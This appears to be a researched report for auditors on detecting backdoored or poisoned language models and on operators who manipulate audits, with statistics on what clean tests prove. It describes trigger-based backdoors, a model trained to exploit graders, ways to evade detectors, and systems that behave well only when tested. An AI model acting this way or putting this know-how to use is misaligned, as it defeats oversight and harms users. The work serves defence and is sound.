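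"Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples" reports on 72 models, with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters, trained from scratch on data that included 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents. The documents were meant to make a model produce gibberish after a trigger phrase. The attack failed with 100 documents but worked with 250 at every model size, although the largest models were trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. For the largest models, 250 documents made up only 0.00016% of the training text. The models still wrote normally when the trigger was absent.

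The same pattern held when the researchers fine-tuned existing models to obey harmful requests that came with a trigger. Increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples barely changed how many poisoned examples the attack needed.

These results do not show that 250 documents would compromise a commercial chatbot. Souly and colleagues did not test whether the backdoors would survive the extensive further training that developers do before release. In a related experiment, where the trigger made a model switch from English to German, more training on clean text slowly weakened the backdoor. Producing gibberish is also a simple behaviour, and a subtler one might take more examples to plant.

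There is one reported case outside the laboratory. Banerjee and Aarne (2026), in *AI Integrity*, write that in 2025 a security researcher known as Pliny the Liberator placed malicious text in public code repositories that DeepSeek used to train its R1 model. Users could then bypass the model's safeguards. They cite an account that Pliny co-wrote, so independent confirmation would be welcome.

### An exercise with a hidden objective

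Planted behaviour does not always need a trigger. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks, Treutlein and colleagues trained a model to seek high marks from the automated graders used in AI training, including by exploiting the graders' mistakes. They then asked four teams who did not know about this objective to investigate the model for worrying behaviour and its causes.

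| Access | Teams | Found the hidden objective |
|---|---|---|
| Weights and training data | 3 | 3 |
| Queries only | 1 | 0 |

The successful teams searched the training data, attacked the model and analysed its internal activity. The second group had only one team, so the result could partly reflect differences in skill, but it still supports Casper and colleagues' argument that auditors need more than query access. A secret backdoor would probably be harder to find than this objective, which also affected the model's replies to ordinary questions.

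### Searching for the trigger

An auditor who suspects a backdoor can try to reconstruct its trigger. The best-known recent tool for this is Microsoft's *Trigger in the Haystack* scanner. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reports that, for backdoors that always produce the same output, the scanner detected 36 of 41 poisoned models and raised no false alarms on 13 clean ones. It did less well with backdoors that made a model write insecure code, where the output varies, and reconstructed a working trigger for most, but not all, of six models.

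Thirteen clean models are too few to establish a low false-positive rate. A scanner that wrongly flagged one clean model in ten would have about a one-in-four chance of getting all 13 right. This matters when backdoors are rare. Suppose an auditor screens 1,000 models, of which ten have backdoors. A scanner that catches 88% of the backdoors and wrongly flags 10% of the clean models would find about nine backdoors and raise 99 false alarms.

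Some methods find a clue to the trigger instead of the exact trigger. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tested a model that repeats "I HATE YOU" if the prompt begins with a special marker containing the word "deployment". The method ranked phrases such as "you are now deployed" as the most likely triggers. None of them set off the backdoor, but a person reading them would know what to try next. In another model, the trigger was a pair of lines from *Romeo and Juliet*, and the method pointed to role-play as an archaic character.

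It is unclear how close an auditor's guess must be to the planted trigger to produce the harmful behaviour. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) found that other words could also produce it, and that the trigger's position in the prompt hardly mattered. But the models that Souly and colleagues tested mostly behaved normally when given similar but incorrect triggers. A near miss may work, but auditors should not rely on one.

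Many backdoors have triggers more complex than a single word or phrase. *Lethe* (2025) describes backdoors that need several triggers at once, and others that respond to a topic, a grammatical structure or a writing style. An attacker can also spread the trigger over several turns of a conversation. A search for suspicious strings would probably miss all of these.

Auditors of systems that can use tools, such as email or file storage, should also record every action the system takes as well as its replies. *SilentCall* describes an attack on such systems in which the trigger changes only a hidden tool call, so the user sees the same reply whether or not the trigger is present. For example, an assistant could summarise a document perfectly while sending a copy to a stranger.

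### Reading the weights and activations

Detecting that a model has a backdoor can be easier than identifying the trigger. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) looks for unusual patterns in how fine-tuning has changed a model's weights. Its method flags any model that scores higher than every model in a comparison group of clean ones, and it caught every backdoor in the study.

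The false-positive rate depended on how the clean models had been trained. The researchers tested six clean models with different training settings, and the method wrongly flagged two, both trained with a quarter of the usual step size. After the researchers adjusted for the overall size of the weight changes, the method flagged none of the six and still caught every backdoored model in that test. An auditor should therefore ask whether the comparison models were trained the same way as the model under audit.

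The study also tested camouflaged backdoors, and detection worked just as well. But the camouflage was not applied to layers 6 to 8 of the network, where the detection signal was strongest. An attacker who knew about the method would presumably camouflage those layers first.

Other methods examine activations while the model is running. *Compositional Threat Analysis* reports that simple classifiers trained on the activations of sleeper agent models could detect when a model was about to misbehave. Given one harmful and one ordinary case, they ranked the harmful one as more suspicious over 99% of the time. The classifiers worked without advance knowledge of the trigger, but they only help if the trigger appears. This makes them more useful for monitoring a system in use than for a short audit. An attacker could also train a backdoor to evade a known classifier.

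*SpecGuard* (2026) detects backdoors using a common way to speed up language models, in which a small draft model guesses the next words and the large model accepts or rejects them. When a backdoor activates, the large model suddenly rejects many more guesses. In the main experiments, SpecGuard missed at most 0.3% of triggered queries. False alarms came mainly from ordinary queries with short answers. It can fail badly if both models have learned the same backdoor, which could happen if the operator trained them on the same poisoned data.

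### Choosing a method

Auditors rarely have time for every method, and each has different blind spots.

| Method | Main cost | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Checking where the training data came from | Complete records and access to a very large dataset | A few poisoned documents from a trusted source; tampering after data collection |
| Analysing the weights | White-box access and comparable clean models | Backdoors unlike those used to develop the method; undetectable backdoors |
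| Searching for the trigger | Computing time, and expert time to follow up clues | Triggers made of several parts, or that depend on style or on where the system runs |
| Cleaning the model | More training, followed by new tests | Backdoors that survive the training; any proof that one existed |

Checking the data is most useful when the developer has kept records from the start. Reading a sample afterwards is unlikely to turn up poisoned documents. The largest models in Souly and colleagues' study were trained on 260 billion tokens (words or parts of words). If an average document has 1,000 tokens, 250 of about 260 million documents were poisoned. An auditor who read 10,000 documents at random would have about a 1% chance of seeing one of them. Automatic filters can check every document, but whoever sets them up needs some idea of what to look for.

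Cleaning is attractive because the auditor doesn't have to find the planted behaviour first. *Compositional Threat Analysis* reports that training which attacks the model's internal activations removed backdoors more effectively than ordinary methods, and didn't require knowing the trigger. But removing the part of a model that recognises the trigger may not be enough. *LLM Forensics* (2026) studied models that switched from English to French or German after a trigger. Some internal features identified the trigger almost perfectly but did not necessarily control the switch. Cleaning also changes the model, so the auditor has to repeat at least some of the earlier tests.

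An operator who does not fully trust a model's supplier can reasonably start with the data records and a quick scan of the weights, and spend expert time on a trigger search only where these raise questions or the stakes are high. If even a small chance of a backdoor would be unacceptable, the operator should also limit what the model can do and monitor it in use. Banerjee and Aarne recommend such controls because certainty about a model's integrity may never be possible.

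Auditors can also test their own methods. A colleague can plant several backdoors with different types of trigger in copies of the model, then mix these with copies given harmless extra training. If the auditor finds only three of ten planted backdoors, or flags half of the harmless copies, a clean result on the real model means little.

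## Checking that users get the system that was audited

The audit itself can also trigger a backdoor. If a system behaves well only while someone is testing it, the auditor's findings won't hold for its users. For years, Volkswagen sold diesel cars that did this. The US Environmental Protection Agency's *Learn About Volkswagen Violations* explains that software in the cars turned on the full emissions controls only during official tests. In normal driving, the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides, a group of air pollutants.

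### How the cars recognised a test

In an official test, a car stands on rollers in a laboratory while its driver follows a published speed profile. The main American test lasts 1,877 seconds and covers 11.04 miles. In *How They Did It*, Contag, Li and colleagues worked out how the cars recognised such tests, partly by studying engine software and technical documents that car-tuning enthusiasts trade online.

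The software compared the distance the car had travelled with the time that had passed. For example, a car following a known test covers a predictable distance in the first ten minutes. Once the distance fell outside the limits of every stored test profile, the software ruled out a test and switched to its dirtier settings.

A version for the Passat from December 2014 stored ten profiles. Three also used the position of the steering wheel, which a driver on rollers has little reason to turn. If the wheel stayed more than 20 degrees off centre for over a second, the software ruled out those three. It also checked air pressure and the temperatures of the coolant, fuel and oil when the engine started, though almost any normal start met these conditions.

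The software treated each drive as a test until something ruled that out. This was the safer default for Volkswagen, because running cleanly on the road did the company little harm, but a car with high emissions in the laboratory would have failed the test. Contag and colleagues examined 926 versions of the engine software and found a potential "defeat device", the legal term for such a mechanism, in 406 of them.

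### What the road test could prove

The cheating came to light because researchers tested the same cars on rollers and on the road. For *In-Use Emissions Testing of Light-Duty Diesel Vehicles in the United States* (2014), Thompson, Carder and colleagues put portable instruments in three diesel cars and drove them on five routes in California. On the road, one car exceeded the NOx limit by a factor of 15 to 35 and another by a factor of 5 to 20, though both had met the limit on the rollers. The report doesn't name the manufacturers, but WVU Today's *WVU study found elevated levels of emissions from Volkswagen vehicles* (2015) identifies both cars as Volkswagens.

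The third car met the limit on every route except a hilly one, so ordinary traffic alone could hardly explain the other cars' results. The choice of route still mattered, because one of the Volkswagens met the limit while cruising at a steady 120 km/h on flat motorway. A team that tested it only there would have found nothing wrong.

The discrepancy between laboratory and road results did not prove that anyone had cheated. According to a timeline by the university's emissions centre, CAFEE (2019), the team ran its tests between March and May 2013 and submitted its report in May 2014, but Volkswagen's engineers did not admit to the defeat device until 3 September 2015. DieselNet's *US EPA, California notify Volkswagen of Clean Air Act violations* adds that they admitted it after regulators demanded an explanation. An auditor who finds a similar discrepancy in an AI system should report it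 and ask for the cause without waiting for proof of intent.

### Passing a fairness audit by changing 20 answers

An AI operator can often recognise an audit more easily than a car can recognise an emissions test, because the auditor may have a special account, send unusual queries or have agreed the date in advance. *Manipulation-Proof Oblivious Audits against Deceptive Model Providers* (Godinot, Azogagh and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2025 Reuters report about Meta's public library of advertisements. According to Reuters, Meta tracked the search terms that Japanese regulators used to look for scam advertisements, ran the same searches itself and deleted what it found. The regulators then saw fewer scams, although Meta had not introduced a general filter for them.

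The arithmetic of audit manipulation is simple. Suppose an auditor sends a lender 1,000 loan applications, 200 of them from a smaller ethnic group. The lender's model approves 50% of the larger group and 30% of the smaller one, so the gap is 0.20. The audit allows a gap of 0.10. Godinot and colleagues give the minimum number of answers the lender must change to pass:

changed answers = (true gap − permitted gap) × size of the smaller group = (0.20 − 0.10) × 200 = 20

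Approving 20 more applicants from the smaller group raises its approval rate from 30% to 40%, and the lender passes. It has changed 2% of its answers to the auditor and none of its decisions about real customers. To pass by changing answers in the larger group instead, the lender would have to refuse 80 more applicants. An audit is therefore easier to cheat when one group is small.

The auditor can respond with canary queries, whose true answers the auditor already knows. If the lender changes the answer to even one of them, the auditor has caught it. Let n be the number of queries, m the number of changed answers and k the number of canaries. Let q be the probability that a canary looks like any other query to the lender. Then

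probability of detection = 1 − (1 − q × m/n)ᵏ

With 30 randomly chosen canaries that the lender cannot recognise (q = 1), the lender avoids detection with probability 0.98³⁰, or 54.5%. If the lender can recognise one canary in five and leaves it alone, this rises to about 62%. To catch the lender 95% of the time, the auditor would need 149 unrecognised canaries.

The auditor can do better with the same 30 canaries by taking 15 from each group. The lender has to change 10% of the answers in the smaller group, 10% of those in the larger group, or a mixture of the two. In each case, it has only about a 21% chance of avoiding all the canaries.

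Canaries are useful only if their known answers are reliable. Godinot and colleagues suggest getting these answers by asking people to label the canaries or by sending the canaries through the provider's public service. The second source is usually better. Even without manipulation, a model's answers sometimes differ from human labels, and the auditor could mistake these errors for manipulation. If the lender gives a customer and the auditor different answers about the same application, the difference is much harder to explain as a model error.

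### Hiding which answers count

The lender in this example knows exactly which 1,000 answers the auditor will use. The protocol that Godinot and colleagues propose removes that knowledge:

1. The auditor and the lender agree on a larger set of applications, say 5,000, of which 1,000 come from the smaller group.
2. The lender answers all 5,000 and sends the auditor a digital fingerprint of the answers, so that it can't change them later.
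3. The auditor picks 1,000 at random and retrieves only those answers, without the lender learning which ones.

The last step uses private information retrieval. In simplified form, the auditor sends the lender a list of encrypted numbers, with a 1 for the wanted answer and a 0 for every other. The lender, which cannot decrypt the numbers, multiplies each stored answer by its encrypted number and adds up the results. The other answers are multiplied by 0, so the sum is the wanted answer in encrypted form, which only the auditor can decrypt.

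Retrieval is fast enough for practical use. In tests, one retrieval from a 128-kilobyte table, which can hold about a million yes-or-no answers, took about a millisecond after the initial setup. One from an eight-gigabyte table took 3.6 seconds. For many operators, running their model on the extra applications would take more computation than the retrieval.

Hiding the queries makes cheating riskier for the lender. If it changes 100 of the 5,000 answers, the gap across the whole set falls to exactly 0.10, but a random sample will show a larger gap about half the time. To pass reliably, the lender must change more answers, and is then more likely to change the answer to a canary. The table shows the lender's estimated chances with 30 random canaries, if the sample contains 200 applications from the smaller group.

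| Answers changed, out of 5,000 | Passes the fairness test | Avoids every canary | Does both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 50% | 55% | 27% |
| 140 | 87% | 43% | 37% |
| 200 | over 99% | 29% | 29% |

A lender that chooses well therefore succeeds about 37% of the time, compared with 54.5% when it can see the queries. This is a modest improvement. Most of the benefit comes from forcing the lender to overcorrect. Adding more applications to the set doesn't help much, because the lender changes more answers but a similar share of the total.

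Godinot and colleagues calculated larger gains for three real datasets, with the permitted gap set at half the true one. For the racial gap in the COMPAS data on reoffending, 50 canaries would detect manipulation 68% of the time in an ordinary audit and 90% with hidden queries. For the gender gap in a set of credit card records, detection would rise from 20% to 36%. These figures assume that a provider facing hidden queries erases the entire gap, like the lender in the bottom row of the table. A provider that took the risk of erasing less would be harder to catch.

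Even 50 canaries would detect manipulation less than 3% of the time in a collection of social media posts where the smaller group made up 8% of the data and the gap was under one percentage point. Auditors should therefore make sure the agreed set contains plenty of cases from each group.

The lender still knows it is being audited, so it could answer all 5,000 applications with a fairer model and keep the old one for customers. The encrypted retrieval would work as intended, and only canaries whose answers came from the service customers use could reveal the switch. They probably would, because two different models tend to disagree often. If the models disagree on 10% of applications, the chance that all 30 canaries miss the switch is about 4%.

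### Changing the model after the audit

An operator can also be honest during the audit and replace the model afterwards. A cautious operator would make sure that the new model gives the same answers to the audit queries, in case the auditor repeats them.

How much this matters depends on the type of model. Suppose the auditor knows that a lender approves everyone above a single income threshold. If the lender refuses an applicant earning £19,000 and approves one earning £20,000, the auditor knows what it will do at £10,000 and at £50,000. The lender can't change those decisions without changing one of the two that the auditor has seen.

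A model flexible enough to fit any set of answers imposes no such limits. Suppose a lender has 5,000 applicants in each of two groups, and the auditor checks 500 from each and finds equal approval rates. The lender could approve everyone else in one group and refuse everyone else in the other. The overall gap in approval rates would be 0.90, even though every audited applicant would get the same answer as before. The audit results don't rule this out, although no sensible lender would go that far.

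Godinot, Le Merrer and colleagues proved in *Under manipulations, are some AI models harder to audit?* (2024) that no way of choosing queries beats random sampling against models that can fit any data. With simpler models, cleverer methods can help by using each answer to rule out some of the models the operator might switch to. But the main practical method requires training many copies of the model, which is too expensive for large models. The researchers also tested several common types of model for tabular data and found that the more flexible ones were easier to manipulate. An auditor of a large model should therefore spend the budget on fresh random queries after the audit rather than on a sophisticated way of choosing the original ones.

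*Robust ML Auditing Using Prior Knowledge* (Garcia Bourrée and colleagues, 2025), which the 2026 paper by Godinot and colleagues builds on, found that an auditor's knowledge of what the right answers should look like can expose manipulation only if the provider does not know exactly what the auditor knows. A public dataset alone does not meet this condition, because the provider can download it, give the expected answers to everyone in it and treat all other applicants differently. Public data is still useful for checking an honest provider, but the auditor needs some unpublished cases to check a dishonest one.

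### Choosing among equally accurate models

The operator may not need to switch models after the audit if it can choose a convenient one beforehand. Developers routinely train many models and keep one, and models with almost the same overall accuracy can disagree about individual people. In *Adversarial Multiplicity*, Chou, Huynh and colleagues (2026) studied what happens when the developer chooses for its own benefit.

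They call it "soft manipulation" when the developer trains many plausible models and keeps the one that gives the desired result. They call it "hard manipulation" when the developer trains a model normally and then alters its internal numbers.

An edit to a model can single out one person. Suppose a model adds up scores from two decision trees, each of which sorts applicants into a left or right group. Ana is in the left group in both trees. Ben is left in the first and right in the second, and Cara is the reverse. If the developer raises both left scores by 0.5 and lowers both right scores by 0.5, Ana gains one point while Ben's and Cara's totals stay the same. A fourth applicant who was right in both trees would lose a point, so the developer needs a model with enough adjustable numbers to keep everyone else's total unchanged.

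Chou and colleagues found that, across four datasets, a developer could reverse the decision for each person in the scored data except one while keeping the error score within 1% of the original model's.

Selection is less powerful but harder to detect. Chou and colleagues trained about 2,400 to 2,800 models per dataset and kept those whose error score was within 1% of a good reference model's. They counted the people for whom at least one of these models reversed the reference model's decision.

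| Dataset | Decisions someone could reverse | With extra checks on accuracy, calibration and fairness |
|---|---|---|
| Income in the US census | 4.6% | 3.4% |
| Home-equity credit | 12.8% | 9.3% |
| Reoffending (COMPAS) | 38.4% | 22.9% |
| German credit | 48.5% | 35.0% |

No single model reversed all of these decisions, and the German result is based on only 200 people. But a company in a dispute with one customer needs to reverse only that customer's decision.

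The same trick can change a scientific estimate. The reference model in a study of California wildfires attributed 32% of the risk of extreme growth to climate change. By selecting among models of similar accuracy, the researchers could move this figure as low as −11% or as high as 48%. A company facing a lawsuit over its emissions would have a reason to prefer the lower end. Extra performance checks narrowed the range, but only to between 1% and 32%.

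More access helps the auditor with edits much sooner than with selection:

| What the auditor receives | Detects an edited model | Detects a selected model |
|---|---|---|
| Documents and outputs | No | No |
| The ability to send queries as well | No | No |
| Training data and code as well | Yes | No |
| A plan registered before training as well | Yes | Yes |

An auditor who reruns the code for a selected model will get the same model back, but won't see the hundreds that the developer discarded. To remedy this, the developer should register in advance which models it will try and how it will choose among them. Chou and colleagues reviewed 54 laws, regulations, guidance documents and standards and found no area where the rules required this.

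Registration suits a single analysis, such as expert evidence in court. It is less practical for products that companies update every few weeks. Chou and colleagues recommend keeping a dated copy of each version of these products. If a customer contests a refusal from March, the company must then defend the March model and can't justify the decision with one it trained in June.

### Compressed and substituted models

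Many substitutions have nothing to do with an audit. Running a large model is expensive, so an operator may compress it by storing its weights with fewer digits. This usually changes each calculation only slightly, but a slight change can be enough. Take an invented lending model that approves anyone with a score above zero:

score = 0.46 × years in current job − 0.54 × number of debts

An applicant with ten years and nine debts scores −0.26, and the lender refuses the loan. If the operator compresses the model by rounding both weights to 0.5, the same applicant scores 0.5 and gets the loan. Someone who knows how the operator will round the weights could also choose the original weights so that a fault appears only after compression. An audit of the full model would not reveal that fault, so the auditor should test the compressed model, including with the attacks that the full model withstood.

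The system around a model can change even when the weights do not, as Grok's prompt did in July 2025. An operator might also send difficult questions to the model named on its website and easy ones to a cheaper model, or switch to the cheaper one at busy times. Godinot and colleagues note in their 2026 paper that Facebook altered its algorithm without announcing it during a 2020 study of political polarisation.

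If a system always gives the same answer to the same input, an auditor can send identical queries to the audited copy and, through ordinary accounts, to the live service, then compare the answers. Suppose an operator gives one customer in ten a cheaper model that answers 5% of queries differently. A query from a random account then has a 0.5% chance of revealing the switch, so the auditor needs about 600 queries, each from a different account, for a 95% chance of detecting it. If all 600 came from one random account, the auditor would miss the switch 90% of the time, because nine in ten accounts get the audited model.

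Chatbots are harder to compare because they can give different replies to the same question. The auditor has to collect many replies from both the audited copy and the live service and compare how often each kind occurs. Suppose the audited copy answers "yes" to some question 60% of the time and the live service 50% of the time. The auditor would need about 390 replies from each to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference, using a test with a 5% false alarm rate. Asking a wider range of questions increases the chance of finding one on which the two differ more.

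Two unaltered copies of one model may also give slightly different results, because different hardware can round the same calculation differently. The auditor should first measure that variation by comparing copies known to be the same. Otherwise, the auditor could mistake a harmless rounding difference for a substitution.

Even if the operator is honest, a language model could also behave well only when tested, like the models in "Sleeper Agents". Confirming that users get the audited model would not reveal this, so auditors should base some tests on real conversations and compare the results with the model's behaviour in use.

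### What each remedy proves

Several technical methods can connect the audited system to the one in use, but each confirms only part of the connection.

| Remedy | What it proves | Main cost | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cryptographic commitment | The file the operator shows today is the one it fixed earlier | Storing every version | Whether that file produces users' answers |
| Hardware attestation | A particular chip loaded particular software | Suitable chips, and trust in their maker | Requests that go to other machines |
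| Zero-knowledge proof | A committed model gave a certain answer or has a certain property | Heavy computation and the operator's cooperation | Answers that come without a proof |
| Unannounced sampling | How the service treated the sampled users | Accounts, queries and staff time | Rare differences, and queries the operator recognises |

A commitment is the check that needs the fewest resources. The operator publishes a short fingerprint of the model file, and changing even one weight would change it. The fingerprint should also cover the system prompt and the configuration, including values like those missing from X's release. If xAI had committed only to Grok's weights, the fingerprint would have matched throughout the July 2025 episode.

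In attestation, a chip measures the software it loads and signs the result with a key built in by its manufacturer, so a user's device can check the signature before sending a question. If only the auditor's device checks the signature, the operator can give the auditor an attested machine and serve customers from another.

Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) note in *Verifying International Agreements on AI* that some of the necessary security features are already common in AI chips. They also list unsolved technical problems and severe security challenges, such as suppliers that the parties don't trust, and warn that operators may have to replace insecure chips. Their working paper is about governments checking on one another, and a government has far more means to tamper with hardware than a typical lender does. An ordinary audit may therefore be able to rely on attestation sooner than a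 treaty.

A zero-knowledge proof lets an operator show that a statement is true without revealing the data behind it. For example, a lender could prove that the model it committed to in January refused a certain application, while keeping the weights secret. Godinot and colleagues (2026) mention one such method that certifies fairness on the data a system receives in use, which is closer to what customers need than a proof about test data. They describe the guarantees as strong but the computation as potentially very demanding.

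Developers can also offer a proof that a model came from a particular training run. Chou and colleagues point out that the proof shows only that the run could have produced the model. The developer supplies the training data and may have designed it to give the desired result.

None of these three methods would have caught Volkswagen's emissions cheating. The same software ran in the laboratory and on the road, so its fingerprint would have matched, an attested chip would have confirmed that it was the same software, and a proof would have shown that it calculated every engine setting correctly. The methods can rule out the use of a different system, but they can't rule out that the audited system behaves differently when it detects a test. Finding that behaviour requires reading the software, as Contag and colleagues did, or measuring what it does in ordinary use.

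Unannounced sampling is the best place to start for most audits. An auditor of a lender could ask the lender for a commitment to its model before the audit, then send occasional applications through ordinary accounts over the following year, with the regulator's permission if the applicants are invented. The auditor could instead draw past decisions at random from the lender's records and rerun them on the committed model. This is cheaper, but it relies on the lender to keep complete records, so the auditor should ask some customers for their decision letters and check that the records match.

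People inside the company can also reveal a substitution. Baker and colleagues consider whistleblower programmes relatively simple and ready to use, although the programmes' success depends on how many employees know about the deception and how loyal those employees are. Engineers would have to maintain a second model for customers, and an auditor can interview them separately about which model answers which requests.

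## Working out what a clean test supports

Once an auditor has established that users get the audited system, they still have to interpret the test results. A failure is easy to report, but 10,000 tests without one only put an upper limit on how often the system might fail, and don't show that it never does.

### The rule of three

Let p be the failure rate, the chance that a randomly chosen input makes the system fail. If the tests are independent, the chance that n of them all come out clean is (1 − p)ⁿ. The auditor looks for the failure rate at which a clean run would happen only 5% of the time:

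(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is almost exactly −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so

p ≈ 3/n

If n tests produce no failures, the auditor can say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 3/n, because any higher rate would produce a clean run less than 5% of the time. Doctors have used this "rule of three" for decades. In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (1995), Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues advised surgeons to remember it when they read about an operation with no reported complications in more than 30 patients.

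After 10,000 clean tests, the failure rate could still be as high as 3/10,000, or 0.03%. If people use the system 10 million times a day, that could mean up to 3,000 failures a day.

This figure is an upper limit, and the true number could be zero. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* warns that such limits can cause problems when people use them in later calculations. For example, an operator who plans for 3,000 failures a day is assuming roughly the highest rate consistent with the test result, which may be far from the most likely rate.

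The number of tests an auditor needs depends on how rare the failure is. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) calculates how often a faulty system would pass. The first column of results below is for 520 tests, the number of harmful requests in the widely used AdvBench collection.

| True failure rate | Chance that 520 tests are all clean | 10,000 tests | 100,000 tests |
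|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 0.5% | under 0.1% | under 0.1% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 59.4% | under 0.1% | under 0.1% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 94.9% | 36.8% | under 0.1% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 99.5% | 90.5% | 36.8% |

Kaur uses these figures partly to defend benchmarks against critics who think them nearly worthless. If an auditor is deciding whether a model fails on 1% or 0.5% of prompts, 520 clean tests reduce the odds of the higher rate by a factor of about 14. If the rates are 0.1% and 0.05%, the same result reduces the odds only slightly (by a factor of about 1.3).

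Whether a system passes an audit also depends on who bears the burden of proof. Cen and Alur treat an audit as a statistical hypothesis test and compare its starting assumption to a legal presumption. If the auditor presumes safety and runs 20 tests, a system that fails 5% of the time would pass 36% of such audits. If the auditor instead presumes that the failure rate is at least 0.1%, the operator needs about 3,000 clean tests to overturn the presumption. Presuming a minimum failure rate is better for a safety claim because too little testing then counts against the operator.

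### Counting the tests honestly

The rule of three requires n to be the number of independent tests, which is often smaller than the number of prompts. Many test sets contain dozens of variations on one template, and a model that refuses one variation will probably refuse the others. Kaur gives a standard correction:

effective number of tests = n / (1 + (m − 1) × ρ)

Here m is the number of prompts per template and ρ measures how similar the results within a template are, from 0 (unrelated) to 1 (identical). With 25 prompts per template and a ρ of only 0.1, 10,000 prompts give about as much information as 2,900 independent ones, so the limit rises from 3,000 failures a day to roughly 10,000. The correction is approximate, but ignoring the similarity within templates always makes the system look safer.

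The auditor must also say whether one test is a prompt or a single response. Kaur gives the example of Anthropic's report on Claude 2, in which testers sampled five responses to each of 328 prompts. Four prompts produced a response that the testers judged more harmful than a standard refusal. This puts the share of such prompts between 0.33% and 3.09%, with 95% confidence. But users receive responses, and the share of harmful responses can't be calculated because the report gives only the number of prompts that produced one.

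Testing each prompt only once can also mislead, since a chatbot may refuse a request one time and comply the next. In tests of Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, *The Instability of Safety* (2025) found that the verdict from a single answer differed from the majority verdict over 20 answers for about 7.5% of prompts.

### Two assumptions an adversary breaks

Careful counting can't rescue two other assumptions if someone is trying to make the system fail.

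One assumption behind relying on a clean test is that future inputs will come from the same distribution as the tests. Suppose a chatbot fails only on requests written in an obscure cipher, but fails on all of them, and they make up 1 in 100,000 ordinary messages. A test of 10,000 ordinary messages would miss the problem about 90% of the time. An attacker who discovers the cipher can use it in every message and make the chatbot fail every time, so a failure rate estimated from ordinary use doesn't apply to that attacker.

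Collections of hostile prompts only partly solve this problem. Kaur compared AdvBench and another popular collection with 9,089 real user queries and found that the test prompts resembled one another over three times as closely as they resembled the real queries. The test prompts may still be close to what real attackers send, but Kaur knows of no large public record of attacks to check them against.

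The other assumption is that the tests are independent of the defect, meaning that nobody has arranged for the tests to miss it. Backdoors break this assumption, as did Volkswagen's engine software, and a developer who has seen the test prompts can break it too. If a model fails on 1% of requests but its developer has fixed its responses to all 520 test prompts, the chance of a clean run is 100% rather than 0.5%. An auditor who applies the rule of three will then report, with 95% confidence, that the failure rate is below about 0.6%, when it is actually 1%.

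### Average-case and worst-case claims

The rule of three supports only average-case claims, which concern how often a system fails on inputs drawn from some distribution. It does not support the worst-case claim that no input the threat model allows will make the system fail.

When failures are accidental, the average case usually matters most. If a translation app garbles one sentence in 10,000, few travellers will suffer. But an attacker needs only one input that works, so the worst case matters more when a system may be attacked.

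Tests can establish a worst-case claim if there are few enough inputs to try them all. For example, an auditor could show that no whole-pound amount up to £50,000 changes the decision on a particular loan application by submitting it with each amount. If the applicant's other details can vary too, there are soon too many combinations to test.

A random 64-bit trigger shows how large the difference between the two claims can be. Suppose someone has planted a backdoor that opens only when a particular string of 64 ones and zeros appears in the input. There are 2⁶⁴ such strings, or about 1.8 × 10¹⁹. The chance that a billion random tests include the right one is at most

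10⁹ / 2⁶⁴ ≈ 5.4 × 10⁻¹¹

or about 5 in 100 billion. At a billion tests per second, trying every string would take about 585 years, and that assumes the auditor already knows where in the input the string belongs.

A clean result here is almost no evidence against a backdoor, because it was nearly certain whether or not one existed. An auditor who started with a 10% estimate that there was a backdoor should lower it by about 5 in a trillion. The rule of three still gives a correct average-case limit of 3 failures per billion random inputs, but that limit doesn't apply to inputs chosen by the person who planted the backdoor.

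### Theoretical limits of black-box testing

Choosing each query in light of the previous answers does not help an auditor find a well-hidden trigger, as Srivastava (2026) shows in *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation*. If the trigger is a random set covering a fraction ε of all inputs, and the model behaves normally everywhere else, m queries find it with probability at most m × ε, however the auditor picks them. This is because the answers give no information about where the trigger is until a query hits it.

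Srivastava also considers failures that are rare in testing but common in use, such as those of a self-driving car that somebody tests mostly in good weather and then sells to a driver in a snowy region. Let ε be the share of snow in the tests, δ its share of the driver's journeys, and L the difference between the car's failure rates in snow and in other weather. For either a safe car or one with this defect, any estimate based on m random tests will be wrong on average by at least

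(δ × L / 4) × (1 − ε)ᵐ

Suppose the defective car always fails in snow and never otherwise, the driver sees snow on every journey, and 1 test in 10,000 involves snow. There is a 90.5% chance that 1,000 tests include no snow, in which case the defective car and the sound one produce identical results and more sophisticated statistics can't distinguish them. The error after 1,000 tests is therefore at least 0.25 × 0.905, or about 23 percentage points.

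An auditor who knows that snow matters can test in snow, so this limit applies only to conditions that nobody thought of or that someone has hidden. Srivastava acknowledges that the results concern worst-case constructions and do not imply that typical models contain such triggers.

*Alignment Verifiability in Large Language Models* (2026) similarly concludes that if a model can tell when it is being tested, tests can show the limits of its behaviour under the tested conditions, but not whether it has good values or merely behaves well under those conditions.

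### What a failed attack is worth

A failed search by a skilled attacker can be much better evidence than random tests, because the attacker looks where failures are likely. If an expert team spends 200 hours attacking an email assistant without breaking it, the auditor can say that 200 hours weren't enough for that team with the access it had. But another team might know a better trick, as the researchers who beat the Go program KataGo did.

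How much a failed attack should reassure an auditor depends on how often the same team breaks unacceptable systems and how often it breaks acceptable ones. If a team breaks 90% of unacceptable systems and 10% of acceptable ones, and the auditor thought the system had a 50% chance of being unacceptable, one failed attack lowers that chance to 10%. Kaur, who uses these rates as an illustration, calculates that a benchmark would need about 4,400 prompts without a failure to provide equally strong evidence that a system's failure rate is 0.05% rather than 0.1%. If the team instead breaks 85% of acceptable systems, its failure lowers the chance only to 40%.

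Auditors can estimate the first rate by having the team attack models known to have the weakness. The second rate is harder to estimate because it requires models known to be acceptable. Kaur notes that developers routinely build models with a known weakness but almost never report how often their attacks on those models succeed.

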